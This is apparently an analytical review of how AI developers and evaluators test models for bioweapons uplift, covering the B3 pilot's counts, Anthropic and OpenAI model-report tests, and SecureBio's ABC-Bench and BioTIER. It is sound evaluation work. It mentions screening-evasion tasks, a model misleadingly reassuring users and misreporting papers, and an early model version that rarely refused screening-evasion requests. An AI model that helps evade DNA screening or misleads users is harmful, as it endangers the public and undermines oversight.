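As a further check, the numbers of responses above the lower threshold on the weighted score come out as 15, 12, 18, 11, 29, 15, 22, 1 and 1, which add to 124. The recovered counts also reproduce ten of the paper's twelve overall percentages.

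| Category | Graded responses (recovered) | Share of tasks | Share of queries | Share of graded responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bioweapon determination | 173 | 12.8% | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| 2. Target selection | 62 | 6.0% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 3. Agent determination | 159 | 6.8% | 9.8% | 12.9% |
| 4. Acquisition | 208 | 20.5% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| 5. Production | 318 | 17.1% | 19.7% | 25.9% |
| 6. Weaponization | 119 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 9.7% |
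| 7. Delivery and execution | 142 | 12.8% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| 8. Attack enhancement | 18 | 4.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 9. Operational security | 29 | 11.1% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Total | 1,228 | | | |

The team ran its 1,010 prompts through the model three times, which is how they produced 1,228 graded responses. The first two runs used the bacterium originally chosen for each prompt, and the third assigned one of three especially dangerous bacteria at random. The graders received the responses from the second and third runs, minus duplicates. A prompt that named no bacterium was the same in both runs and counted once, while a prompt that named one usually counted twice.

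At least 218 prompts must therefore appear twice among the graded responses. The paper describes the 942 as the number of pairs, but it may be the number of different prompts with a usable response, in which case 286 appear twice. The team suggests using the 124 items that passed the threshold as a priority list for making the model safer, but that list may also include some prompts twice and so contain fewer than 124 different prompts.

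Developers sometimes publish percentages without the counts behind them. The B3 pilot shows that this offers little protection, because a reader with enough percentages can work out the counts. There is also little reason to withhold the counts, since they would not help anyone make a weapon.

### Why operational security nearly disappears

Operational security has 11.1% of the schema's tasks and 7.0% of its queries, but only 2.4% of the graded responses. It has about two graded responses per task, compared with sixteen for production.

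The double counting explains only part of this difference. Merging the two runs would have inflated production at the expense of operational security, because prompts about growing bacteria usually have to name one, while prompts about avoiding the police often don't. The effect would be largest if every response except the 29 on operational security was one of a pair. The other 1,199 responses would then come from about 600 prompts, and operational security would have 29 prompts out of 629, or at most 4.6%, which is still well below its share of the queries.

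The rest has at least two innocent explanations. The uplift test removed prompts that a search engine could answer, and advice on avoiding discovery may be easier to find online than advice on production. In that case the category is thin because AI adds little there, and the test isn't missing much. Alternatively, the model may have refused more prompts about operational security than about anything else. It refused 8.1% of prompts, or at least 80, and the paper doesn't divide the refusals by category. If most of them concerned operational security, the suite would cover the subject much better than the graded responses suggest.

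Or the prompt writers may have produced too few prompts about it. Comparing each category's graded responses with its refusals and its number of prompts before the trial would show which explanation is right. Publishing refusals by category would add one column to the table.

The small number of responses in some categories also weakens one of the pilot's conclusions. Ackerman and colleagues found that risk was "relatively similar" across the schema, and concluded that the developer of a model like this one need not concentrate its safeguards on particular categories. But the results for operational security and attack enhancement are based on only 29 and 18 responses, so a single response changes the percentage by several points.

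The larger categories also differ. On the weighted score, 12 of 62 target selection responses (19.4%) passed the lower threshold, compared with 11 of 208 acquisition responses (5.3%). The paper converts its percentages into letter grades and gives both categories an A, so the grades don't show this nearly fourfold difference.

### An average below all its parts

The recovered counts fail to reproduce two of the overall percentages, both for a measure called "Either". A response passes this measure if it reaches the threshold for hazard, or the thresholds for both accuracy and completeness. At the lower threshold, the paper gives a pass rate of 47.6% for all responses, but its table gives rates between 75.9% and 94.4% for the nine categories.

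The overall percentage and the category percentages can't both be right. An overall percentage is an average of the category percentages, weighted by category size, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The category figures add up to 1,119 of 1,228 responses, or 91.1%. At the higher threshold they imply 67.0%, but the paper reports 14.3%.

The definition shows that the table's set is wrong. To count under "Either", a response has to pass the lower threshold for hazard or for completeness. In operational security, two responses passed for hazard and nine for completeness, so at most 11 could count, but the table's 75.9% would mean 22. In all nine categories, the table's "Either" figure is at least as high as the figure for accuracy alone, so the team may have counted any response that passed on accuracy, whether or not it was complete.

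The category figures would earn the model nine Fs, while the overall figure earns it a C. The team averaged that C with two As to get a B+ at the lower threshold. An F instead of the C would have lowered the grade to about a B−. The overall figure is consistent with the definition, unlike the category figures, so the B+ does not need to change.

The printed formula for the weighted risk score also seems to contain an error. It multiplies five times the hazard score by half the product of accuracy and completeness. With the model's average scores of 3.43, 7.32 and 4.75, these two parts are 17.2 and 17.4, and their product is about 298. The paper reports an average of 32.81, with thresholds of 55 and 70. Adding the two parts would give 34.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, before some small adjustments to both. A multiplication sign has probably replaced a plus sign. The results are consistent with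 one another, so the error is more likely to be in the printed formula than in the calculation.

These checks required only a definition and enough percentages to compare with it, without access to any prompt or response. That is a good reason for evaluators to publish results by category even when they have to withhold the tasks.

### What the counts leave out

The count table doesn't show how tasks are distributed within a category. Acquisition, for example, has 24 tasks and five elements, which include finding equipment, people and a place to work. The tasks might be spread evenly across the elements, or most of them might concern just one. A count for each element would show the distribution, at least for the five categories whose elements are already public.

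The table also doesn't show which tasks matter most, although the team's experts marked every task as essential or merely helpful and rated how much AI might contribute. The number of essential tasks in each category would let readers judge whether 13 tasks on operational security is a lot or a little, and it's hard to see how an attacker could use it. The ratings of AI's potential would come closer to the expert shortlist that Bostrom warned about, so the team has a better case for showing them only to vetted reviewers.

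The second complaint about earlier tests was that they don't account for differences between attackers, and readers can't use the table to check whether the schema does better. Experts and non-experts both wrote queries, but the table doesn't show how many came from each group. If trained microbiologists wrote nearly all the surviving production queries, the category would be a poor test of what an amateur might ask, but the table would still show 268 queries.

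A more basic uncertainty is whether real attackers would ask these questions at all. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody involved in the project has planned or carried out a biological attack. The ten experts reasoned from past cases and their work on threat assessment, and the counts cannot reveal a task that none of them thought of. The team cites Barnett and Thiergart's point that evaluators have to be at least as good as attackers at thinking of ways to misuse a model. It accepts that someone with strong motives might find a route the experts missed, so it recommends using the benchmark alongside red teaming.

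The schema's critics have focused on its structure. In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) call it an important step, but mainly "task-centric". They say that it lacks a rubric for escalation, meaning a scale for how far a model has moved from refusing towards giving practical help, and that it does not describe misuse as a process with a life cycle. Their own taxonomy, which has ten categories and 22 techniques, describes how people might misuse an AI system rather than how they would make a weapon.

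The complaint about escalation is only partly fair. The pilot's completeness scale serves a similar purpose for individual responses, running from 0 for a vague answer to 10 for one with enough detail to carry out the task. But because it scores each response separately, it would not detect a model that gave ten harmless-looking answers that together amounted to a plan.

Readers can't tell from the published counts whether B3 avoids this problem of untested links. The team assigned every query to a single task and element, so the categories would add up to 1,361 whether or not any query involved two stages. The red-team exercises were partly meant to produce prompts that cut across tasks, so B3 may well contain some. But the table doesn't reflect those prompts, because it covers only the queries, which the team counted before it wrote the prompts.

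Links matter more when the model is an agent, which can use tools and work through a series of steps on its own. Provatas and colleagues tested two biological research agents and three ordinary chatbots on ten categories of request. The agents gave at least an abstract plan in every category, while the chatbots mostly refused. But the test compared the public web versions of five separate products, and Provatas and colleagues note that differences between underlying models can distort comparisons of unrelated systems. A cleaner comparison used a single model on WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The model answered 74.6% of the biology and chemistry questions correctly by itself and 78.5% when run as an agent.

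The improvement is modest, but WMDP mainly tests knowledge, and an agent's main advantage is carrying out long tasks. Ackerman and colleagues say that their current benchmark does not account for models connected to automated laboratories or specialised biological tools, and that future versions will have to give more attention to agents.

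## Biological tests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's model reports, and what outside readers found

While the B3 team published a count for every category of its schema, AI developers usually describe each biological test in a model report in a sentence or a paragraph, so readers have to infer from the wording which stages of an attack the tests cover. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published some of the fullest descriptions, and several outside readers have checked them for gaps.

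### Anthropic: separate tests with thresholds

Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In the first (CB-1), people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use an AI model to make and deploy a known kind of weapon. In the second (CB-2), a well-resourced team develops a new weapon, using the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

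In its 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the first threshold, while admitting that this is hard to establish with confidence. It concludes that the model has not crossed the second, CB-2. Gaps in the tests matter much more for CB-2. If a developer already assumes its model can help novices and has added safeguards to match, incomplete novice tests make little difference. But the CB-2 conclusion is that the model lacks an ability, and tests that skip a stage could miss that ability. Similarly, OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as having "High" biological and chemical capability, the lower of its two levels of concern.

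Anthropic ran five automated biological tests on Mythos 5.1 and published the score at which it would consider each result notable.

| Test | Type of weapon | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long-form virology tasks | Known | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| VCT, virology questions with images | Known | Average expert score, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evasion of DNA synthesis screening | Known | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens by at least one method | One pathogen of ten |
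| RNA sequence prediction and design | Novel | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people; a second level is above the best person | Passed the first level |
| AAV capsid packaging prediction | Novel | Better than simple use of an existing protein model | Passed |

In the long-form tasks, the model works as an agent to design a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. The screening test covers the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. In the RNA test, the model receives sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. AAVs are harmless viruses that doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. In the AAV test, the model predicts which of 1,000 altered AAV shells will assemble properly.

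Two long-form tasks are very few for a category, but this matters little here because Mythos 5.1 passed both. The screening test has a more serious problem, and Anthropic plans to retire it. Its automatic grading can pass a design that would not produce a working virus and reject one that might be valid, so the company doubts that scores predict real success well. These are weak tasks in the sense of the burglary example, and readers know this only because Anthropic explained the problem.

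Mythos 5.1 reached a notable level on both novel-weapon tests, but neither settles the CB-2 question, because Anthropic regards the skills they measure as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. The company bases its conclusion mostly on exercises in which experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model, then rated how much it had helped and how feasible the result was. The scale for help runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

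A second exercise was defensive. Anthropic ran it with Frontier Design Group, one of the two companies behind B3. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best microbiologist team beat one of the plant pathologist teams on every measure. This is quite strong evidence that a model can fill gaps in expertise, and the exercise didn't require anyone to design a weapon. It's weaker evidence about weapons work, where the scarce knowledge may be different.

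Anthropic lists the weaknesses it considers disqualifying for CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, it reassured users about practical obstacles until they challenged it, and it misjudged how specific a laboratory protocol had to be. It also sometimes misreported a scientific paper's findings, an error that only someone familiar with the field would catch.

### OpenAI: five stages and a shelf of troubleshooting tests

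In its 2025 model reports, OpenAI described one biological test, a set of long-form questions, by the stages of an attack it covered: ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing enough of the agent), formulation (putting it into a form suitable for release) and release. The list shows that OpenAI had considered all five stages, but a reader could not tell whether the questions were spread evenly across them or nearly all concerned one.

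The April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3 model included three other biological tests, all at least partly about troubleshooting. In ProtocolQA, the model has to say what is wrong with a laboratory protocol after the test's creators have introduced an error. OpenAI changed it from multiple choice to open-ended answers. The second covered "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", and the third was a version of the VCT.

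Troubleshooting was still prominent in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October. The addendum lists eight biological tests, including ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a virology troubleshooting set. Four others concern the behaviour of proteins, viruses or plasmids (small rings of DNA), including an AAV packaging test like Anthropic's. The eighth is called "Biorisk knowledge", a title that doesn't show which stage it covers.

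OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) groups the biological tests by purpose. Some help decide whether a model has High capability, others whether it has reached the more serious Critical level, and the rest are informational. Readers can more easily see which conclusion a test supports, but they can't tell from the grouping which part of an attack it covers, because both levels involve many stages.

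*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights several new tests in that report. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics, so it is small but well protected against contamination. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

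A third test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much laboratory work the model can do by itself in a simulation. The model must modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results. It must also operate instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. In a real laboratory, this work would take several weeks. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test.

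OpenAI also gave two experts in pandemic science a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist attacker looking for dangerous ideas. OpenAI withheld the findings as an attention hazard, meaning that publishing them might draw attention to harmful insights, but quoted the experts' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

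This is a sensible choice of what to publish and what to withhold. Readers learn the stage, the number of experts, the kind of attacker and the conclusion, and none of this helps an attacker. But the published verdict is a quotation that OpenAI selected from an internal report, so it falls short of what STREAM counts as an attestation.

### Which stages the descriptions cover

OpenAI's five stages don't include design, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a separate stage between ideation and acquisition. Many of the newest tests are about predicting or designing biological sequences, so the table below adds design, making six stages.

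"Tested" means the developer's description names the stage or describes work that clearly belongs to it. "Untested" means the description limits the test to something else. "Can't tell" means the wording would fit either case.

| Test | Ideation | Design | Acquisition | Magnification | Formulation | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions (OpenAI, 2025) | Tested | Can't tell | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
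| Troubleshooting sets (both companies) | Untested | Untested | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Untested |
| Simulated laboratory work (OpenAI) | Untested | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Untested | Untested |
| Search for novel threats (OpenAI) | Tested | Can't tell | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Expert red teaming (Anthropic) | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
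| Long-form virology tasks (Anthropic) | Untested | Tested | Tested | Can't tell | Untested | Untested |
| Screening evasion (Anthropic) | Untested | Untested | Tested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Sequence prediction and design (both companies) | Untested | Tested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench are missing because they measure general research ability, which might help at several stages or at none. The crop-protection exercise is missing because it was about defence.

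Sixteen of the 48 entries are marked "tested", and 11 of those are in the rows for OpenAI's long-form questions and Anthropic's red teaming. Without those two rows, the descriptions would not clearly show that either company had tested magnification, formulation or release.

Both rows rest on brief descriptions. The evidence for the long-form questions is the list of five stages, and the evidence for the red teaming is Anthropic's statement that experts probed the model "across the full biological and chemical weapons development pipeline". The claim may well be true, but the published results are not broken down by stage, so the same description could fit a panel that spent nine-tenths of its time on design and a few minutes on release.

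This would be easy to improve. Anthropic could publish the number of scenarios or expert-hours for each stage, just as it publishes the rubrics.

The table has no column for operational security. Anthropic's red teamers did look at it, since they described the model as very strong at "operational tradecraft" and logistics. OpenAI's five-stage list has no obvious place for questions about it, so a reader can't tell whether the long-form set included any.

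### Hands-on skill and access to a laboratory

Even tests that covered every stage would not answer the most sceptical critics, who argue that making a biological weapon takes hands-on experience and a well-equipped laboratory, and that a chatbot supplies neither. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg considered how well developers' tests dealt with this objection. They classified the biological tests in the latest model reports of eight companies.

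Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found the reports from Google DeepMind and Meta less comprehensive than those from Anthropic and OpenAI. As far as they could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information about whether they ran biological tests.

Some of the question sets came closer to laboratory work than others. Ho and Berg thought the VCT was by far the most informative, because its writers aimed to test practical knowledge that is hard to find online. They were less impressed by ProtocolQA, because its errors are artificial and a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

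Written questions, however good, cannot test what Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge, physical skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Anthropic's and Meta's uplift trials were often text-based too, so they had the same limitation. The tests also did little to cover access to equipment and premises. Ho and Berg thought that one trial, in which people used Claude to plan the acquisition of a weapon, might have partly covered such access, but the description wasn't detailed enough for them to be certain.

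Ho and Berg did not conclude that the sceptics were right. Virologists discussing these risks do not seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles, and not all tacit knowledge is physical, so a high VCT score should still worry someone who thinks tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Many people also already have access to laboratories. Overall, Ho and Berg thought the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but made it plausible enough that Anthropic had been largely right to add safeguards as a precaution.

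Peppin and colleagues had made a related criticism in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which reviews research on language models and specialised biological tools. They found the existing studies immature and often speculative, and asked for analysis of the whole chain from information to harm, not just access to information. They could not establish how much a model helps across that chain because the necessary studies did not yet exist.

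*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

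Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the main comparison could easily have missed a substantial effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate across tasks was that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62.

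The trial is the most direct evidence on hands-on skill, and it suggests that models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It doesn't show what the models of late 2026 would do. It also didn't test whether novices could find a place to work, because the participants were given one. Ho and Berg had already noted that a study may overestimate uplift if it provides the infrastructure, and may underestimate it if it is much shorter than a real attempt and its participants are less determined.

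OpenAI's simulated laboratory test also leaves out the problem of access, because its designers assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility. That is a reasonable way to test whether a model could run such a facility, but it removes the obstacle that the sceptics think would stop an amateur.

### Secrecy explains only some of the missing detail

Ho and Berg accepted that developers have good reasons to withhold some details of their tests. They doubted that those reasons explained all the omissions, because many of the missing details seemed harmless.

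Ho and Berg's main example was the acquisition trial in the report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set a threshold of five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, reachable only if scores could exceed 100%. The report did not give the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the threshold was demanding or impossible to reach. Publishing the maximum score would have settled this without revealing anything about weapons. Ho and Berg also wanted to know who had carried out the red teaming and what kinds of elicitation the testers had used.

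Reed and colleagues looked for such omissions in three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They graded every set of chemical and biological questions in the reports against STREAM, usually with two people grading each set independently. All three authors then met to resolve disagreements, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

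STREAM has 23 criteria if each set of alternatives counts as one. Of these, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. No individual test came close to meeting 16. The best-described test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-described test in the Claude report and 5 of 19 for the one in the Gemini report.

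Developers could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. For the virology test, for instance, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to it, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest.

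No report met any of the other seven criteria, even in part. Those criteria included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have led to a different conclusion about the model.

The missing example questions mattered most for a private test in the Claude report, "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Anthropic said the test had 33 questions and covered specific steps in the weaponization pathway. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for planning, or whether a good answer was a broad summary or a precise technical instruction. They also could not tell which subtasks made up the test, so in effect they saw only a total score.

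Another of their examples concerns difficulty. OpenAI's o3 report gave scores on a version of the VCT in which each question had one correct choice, and o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, where a model has to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The single-choice version may have been too easy to reveal the improvement. The two versions differed only in answer format, so a description by topic and stage would have been the same for both.

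Reed and colleagues did not try to judge whether the tests covered the threat. They looked at three reports from one short period, and some of their grades depended on judgement. STREAM applies only to sets of questions, so they excluded red teaming and uplift trials, on which Anthropic's broadest claim of coverage now depends.

### What later reports changed

Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 includes much of the harmless detail that readers had found missing. It gives the full range of the rating scales and describes each level. For the tests related to novel weapons, it also gives the number of attempts, the time limit and the amount of text the model could process or generate.

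Publishing those limits allowed outsiders to challenge them. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), from a group called MCNAIR, agreed that the model had probably not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but argued that Anthropic might have underestimated the model on the RNA test. People had up to three hours for the task. The model had two hours and a million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the tokens cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had received two to ten times the model's resources. They valued a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour, so two to three hours would cost $300 to $750, or six to fifteen times the cost of the tokens. That comparison leaves out the graphics processor that the model also had.

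A variation Anthropic ran gives this criticism some support. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts by another model to learn from. But Anthropic changed the budget and the starting material together, so the results don't show how much the extra budget contributed.

The review also objected that the CB-2 conclusion depended on too few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Replacing one person on a panel that small could noticeably change the result, so a category can be thin because it has few judges as well as because it has few tasks.

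The private 33-question test no longer appears. Of the six sets of questions that Reed and colleagues graded in the Claude report, Anthropic kept only two for Mythos 5.1, the long-form virology tasks and the VCT. It may have dropped the others because newer models answered nearly everything correctly, a problem that Ho and Berg had found across public biology tests. The dropped sets include a vaguely described one on weaponization, and no automated test now clearly covers that subject, so the gap remains.

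OpenAI seems to have dealt with the difficulty problem for the VCT. The October 2026 list includes a multi-select version, the harder format that SecureBio recommends.

Example questions are still scarce. Anthropic's account of its biological tests on Mythos 5.1 includes none. A redacted item from the long-form tasks would help readers judge whether those tasks resemble what an attacker would have to do. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier reports for detailed test descriptions, but the 2025 report that Reed and colleagues graded had no examples either.

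It also remains unclear what result would convince a developer that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2 described exercises in which teams used the model to work on scientific problems. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for those produced with Claude Opus 5.5. No submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but asked what higher number would have shown that it had.

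The list of disqualifying weaknesses is a partial answer, since it implies that a model without them might cross the threshold. But "rarely produces novel ideas" is hard to turn into a test that a model could clearly pass. Reed and colleagues suggested that developers could publish in advance a set of results that would point to a higher level of risk, without promising to follow it mechanically. This would also help with coverage, because developers would have to decide which stages the evidence should come from.

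Mowshowitz doubted that exercises like these would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' usual failings. The worry is fair, because the exercises measure how people currently use a model. Anthropic itself says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers.

Independent testing can make up for some of these weaknesses. The MCNAIR review criticized Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities, although the company had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks. OpenAI arranged such an assessment for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four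 days before the model's release.

SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra five sets of knowledge questions, two agent tests, and a test of refusals, and its virologists also questioned the model manually. The model scored about 61% on both the original VCT and a revised version whose answers are harder to guess by shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts explain little of its success on the original. One of the agent tests, on evading DNA screening, clearly concerns acquisition. In the other, the model has to rebuild published biological AI tools from scientific papers, which could be useful at several points in an attack.

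SecureBio's summary, like the developers' reports, groups the tests by method, not by stage. But SecureBio's screening test revealed a fault that a description of coverage could not have. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, while previous models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request.

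## SecureBio's ABC-Bench and BioTIER: a pathway of tasks and a table of topics

SecureBio's summary of its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show which stages of an attack they cover, but two 2026 papers describe individual SecureBio suites in much more detail. ABC-Bench, from June, consists of agent tasks that represent steps on one pathway to harm. BioTIER, from July, tests whether models refuse hazardous questions, and its paper includes a table of the number of prompts on each topic.

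### Three steps on one pathway

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles for tests of AI agents' biological abilities. Five concern the quality of the tests. The tests should measure abilities that could help an attacker while revealing as little as possible, let the model use tools, be scored objectively, run quickly enough to repeat on many models, and include precisely described human baselines. The other two concern coverage. A set of tests should sample diverse abilities, and it is especially informative if its tasks match the steps of a pathway, because testers can then estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway.

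ABC-Bench has three tasks, each with up to ten variants. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | What the model has to do | Mean human score | Range of model scores | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | Divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Screening Evasion | Design pieces that suppliers' safety checks would miss | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 | 4 of 8 |
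| Liquid Handling Robot | Write code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 | 8 of 8 |

Liu and colleagues published the tools available to the model and the scoring criteria for every task. They also published the prompts for Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot, but withheld the one for Screening Evasion. Readers still learn that a full score on Screening Evasion requires pieces that get past three kinds of check and can be reassembled into the original sequence. That is enough for them to judge whether the task resembles the real obstacle, which they could rarely do from a category name alone.

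Objective scoring limits what the suite can cover. A computer can check a DNA sequence or a robot script in seconds, but it can't easily check whether a model helped someone buy equipment or keep a culture alive. SecureBio chose steps that were both technically demanding and measurable, according to its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. A model can do most of the work by writing code, which Liu and colleagues consider the most important gap in the suite's coverage.

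### Comparing the models with biologists

The human baseline came from biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. Between 9 and 13 people provided usable results for each task.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all eight models beat the median expert on all three tasks, but for Screening Evasion this holds only for the four models that attempted it often enough to get a score. Of the other four, three refused every time and Claude Opus 4 refused about nine times in ten. The averages leave out refused attempts, so although the suite includes a Screening Evasion task, it provides no useful evidence about how well these four models could do it.

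Developers can prevent this by giving testers a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio had access to a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards, and found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

The scores also don't compare people and models on fully equal terms. The biologists worked from an earlier version of the prompts, which gave more hints about method. They had to write code for jobs that an expert would normally do with a dedicated design tool or by hand, and some lost marks through programming errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have understated the experts' ability. The baseline also doesn't measure uplift, since nobody did the tasks with an AI model's help.

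The team checked the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A human assistant set up the equipment, sent the model photographs of it, and passed on any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The test used a commercial kit and its harmless control DNA, so it was a fairly easy case.

### From separate steps to the whole pathway

Liu and colleagues list six abilities that tests of biological agents could cover, with example tasks for each. ABC-Bench's tasks fall under two of them, manipulating sequences and operating laboratory robots. It has no tasks for the other four, which are combining public sequence data, using specialised biological AI models, buying materials and analysing results. Few testers publish the categories that their own tests don't cover, as Liu and colleagues do.

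All three tasks fall within the Frontier Model Forum's design, acquisition and build stages. None covers growing, preparing or releasing a pathogen, and SecureBio describes the tasks as "a narrow slice" of what an attacker would need. High scores on all three would therefore provide little evidence about a model's ability in the later stages.

They also wouldn't show that a model could complete even this part of the pathway. If a model succeeds at each of three steps 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes all three in about 73% of attempts (0.9³). With ten steps, that falls to about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

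Treating the steps as independent is only a guess, because separate tests don't show whether the same attempts would fail at different steps. If the same tenth of attempts failed at every step, the model would complete the pathway 90% of the time, however many steps it had. If no attempt failed at more than one step, 30% of attempts would fail on a three-step pathway, and all of them would fail on a ten-step pathway. A 90% success rate on each of ten steps could therefore mean anything from 0% to 90% on the whole pathway.

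If an attacker notices each failure and gets one independent second try, the success rate at each step rises to 99%, and the rate for all ten steps rises to about 90%. This assumes that failures are easy to notice and quick to retry, which is more plausible for a program that won't run than for an experiment that takes weeks. In the laboratory test, o4-mini-high usually corrected its code after seeing an error message. It did better there than in simulation, where it didn't always check its own work.

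Even these calculations can't use the ABC-Bench scores directly, because the scores aren't success rates. The tasks award partial credit, so a model might average 0.9 by meeting most of the criteria every time without ever meeting them all. The model also starts each task with clean materials. In the robot task, it receives ready-made DNA instead of the pieces it designed earlier, so a design error can't carry over. Screening Evasion tests one link between steps, because the model must both design the pieces and plan how to reassemble them, but ABC-Bench doesn't test the link from that plan to the robot task.

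Another SecureBio suite, ABLE, covers more consecutive steps. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio describes ABLE as nine tasks along a protein design workflow and gives the tools and scoring for each. In one task the model plans the entire workflow, and in the other eight it carries out parts of it. But some of those eight also start from material the testers prepared, such as a set of designs that the model ranks instead of its own.

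A better test of the links would have the model do the whole job. The simulated laboratory test in OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 comes closer because, according to the description Turner quotes, it measures how much of a workflow the model can "carry out on its own". The evaluator could then publish the step where each attempt failed, which would reveal more than separate scores, without having to publish the task.

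### BioTIER's table of topics

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measures refusals instead of ability. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, which the team sorted into three sets. Models should refuse to answer 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics for almost all users. They should refuse another 149, on dual-use research, for the general public but answer them for verified scientists. They should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though some are close to the boundary.

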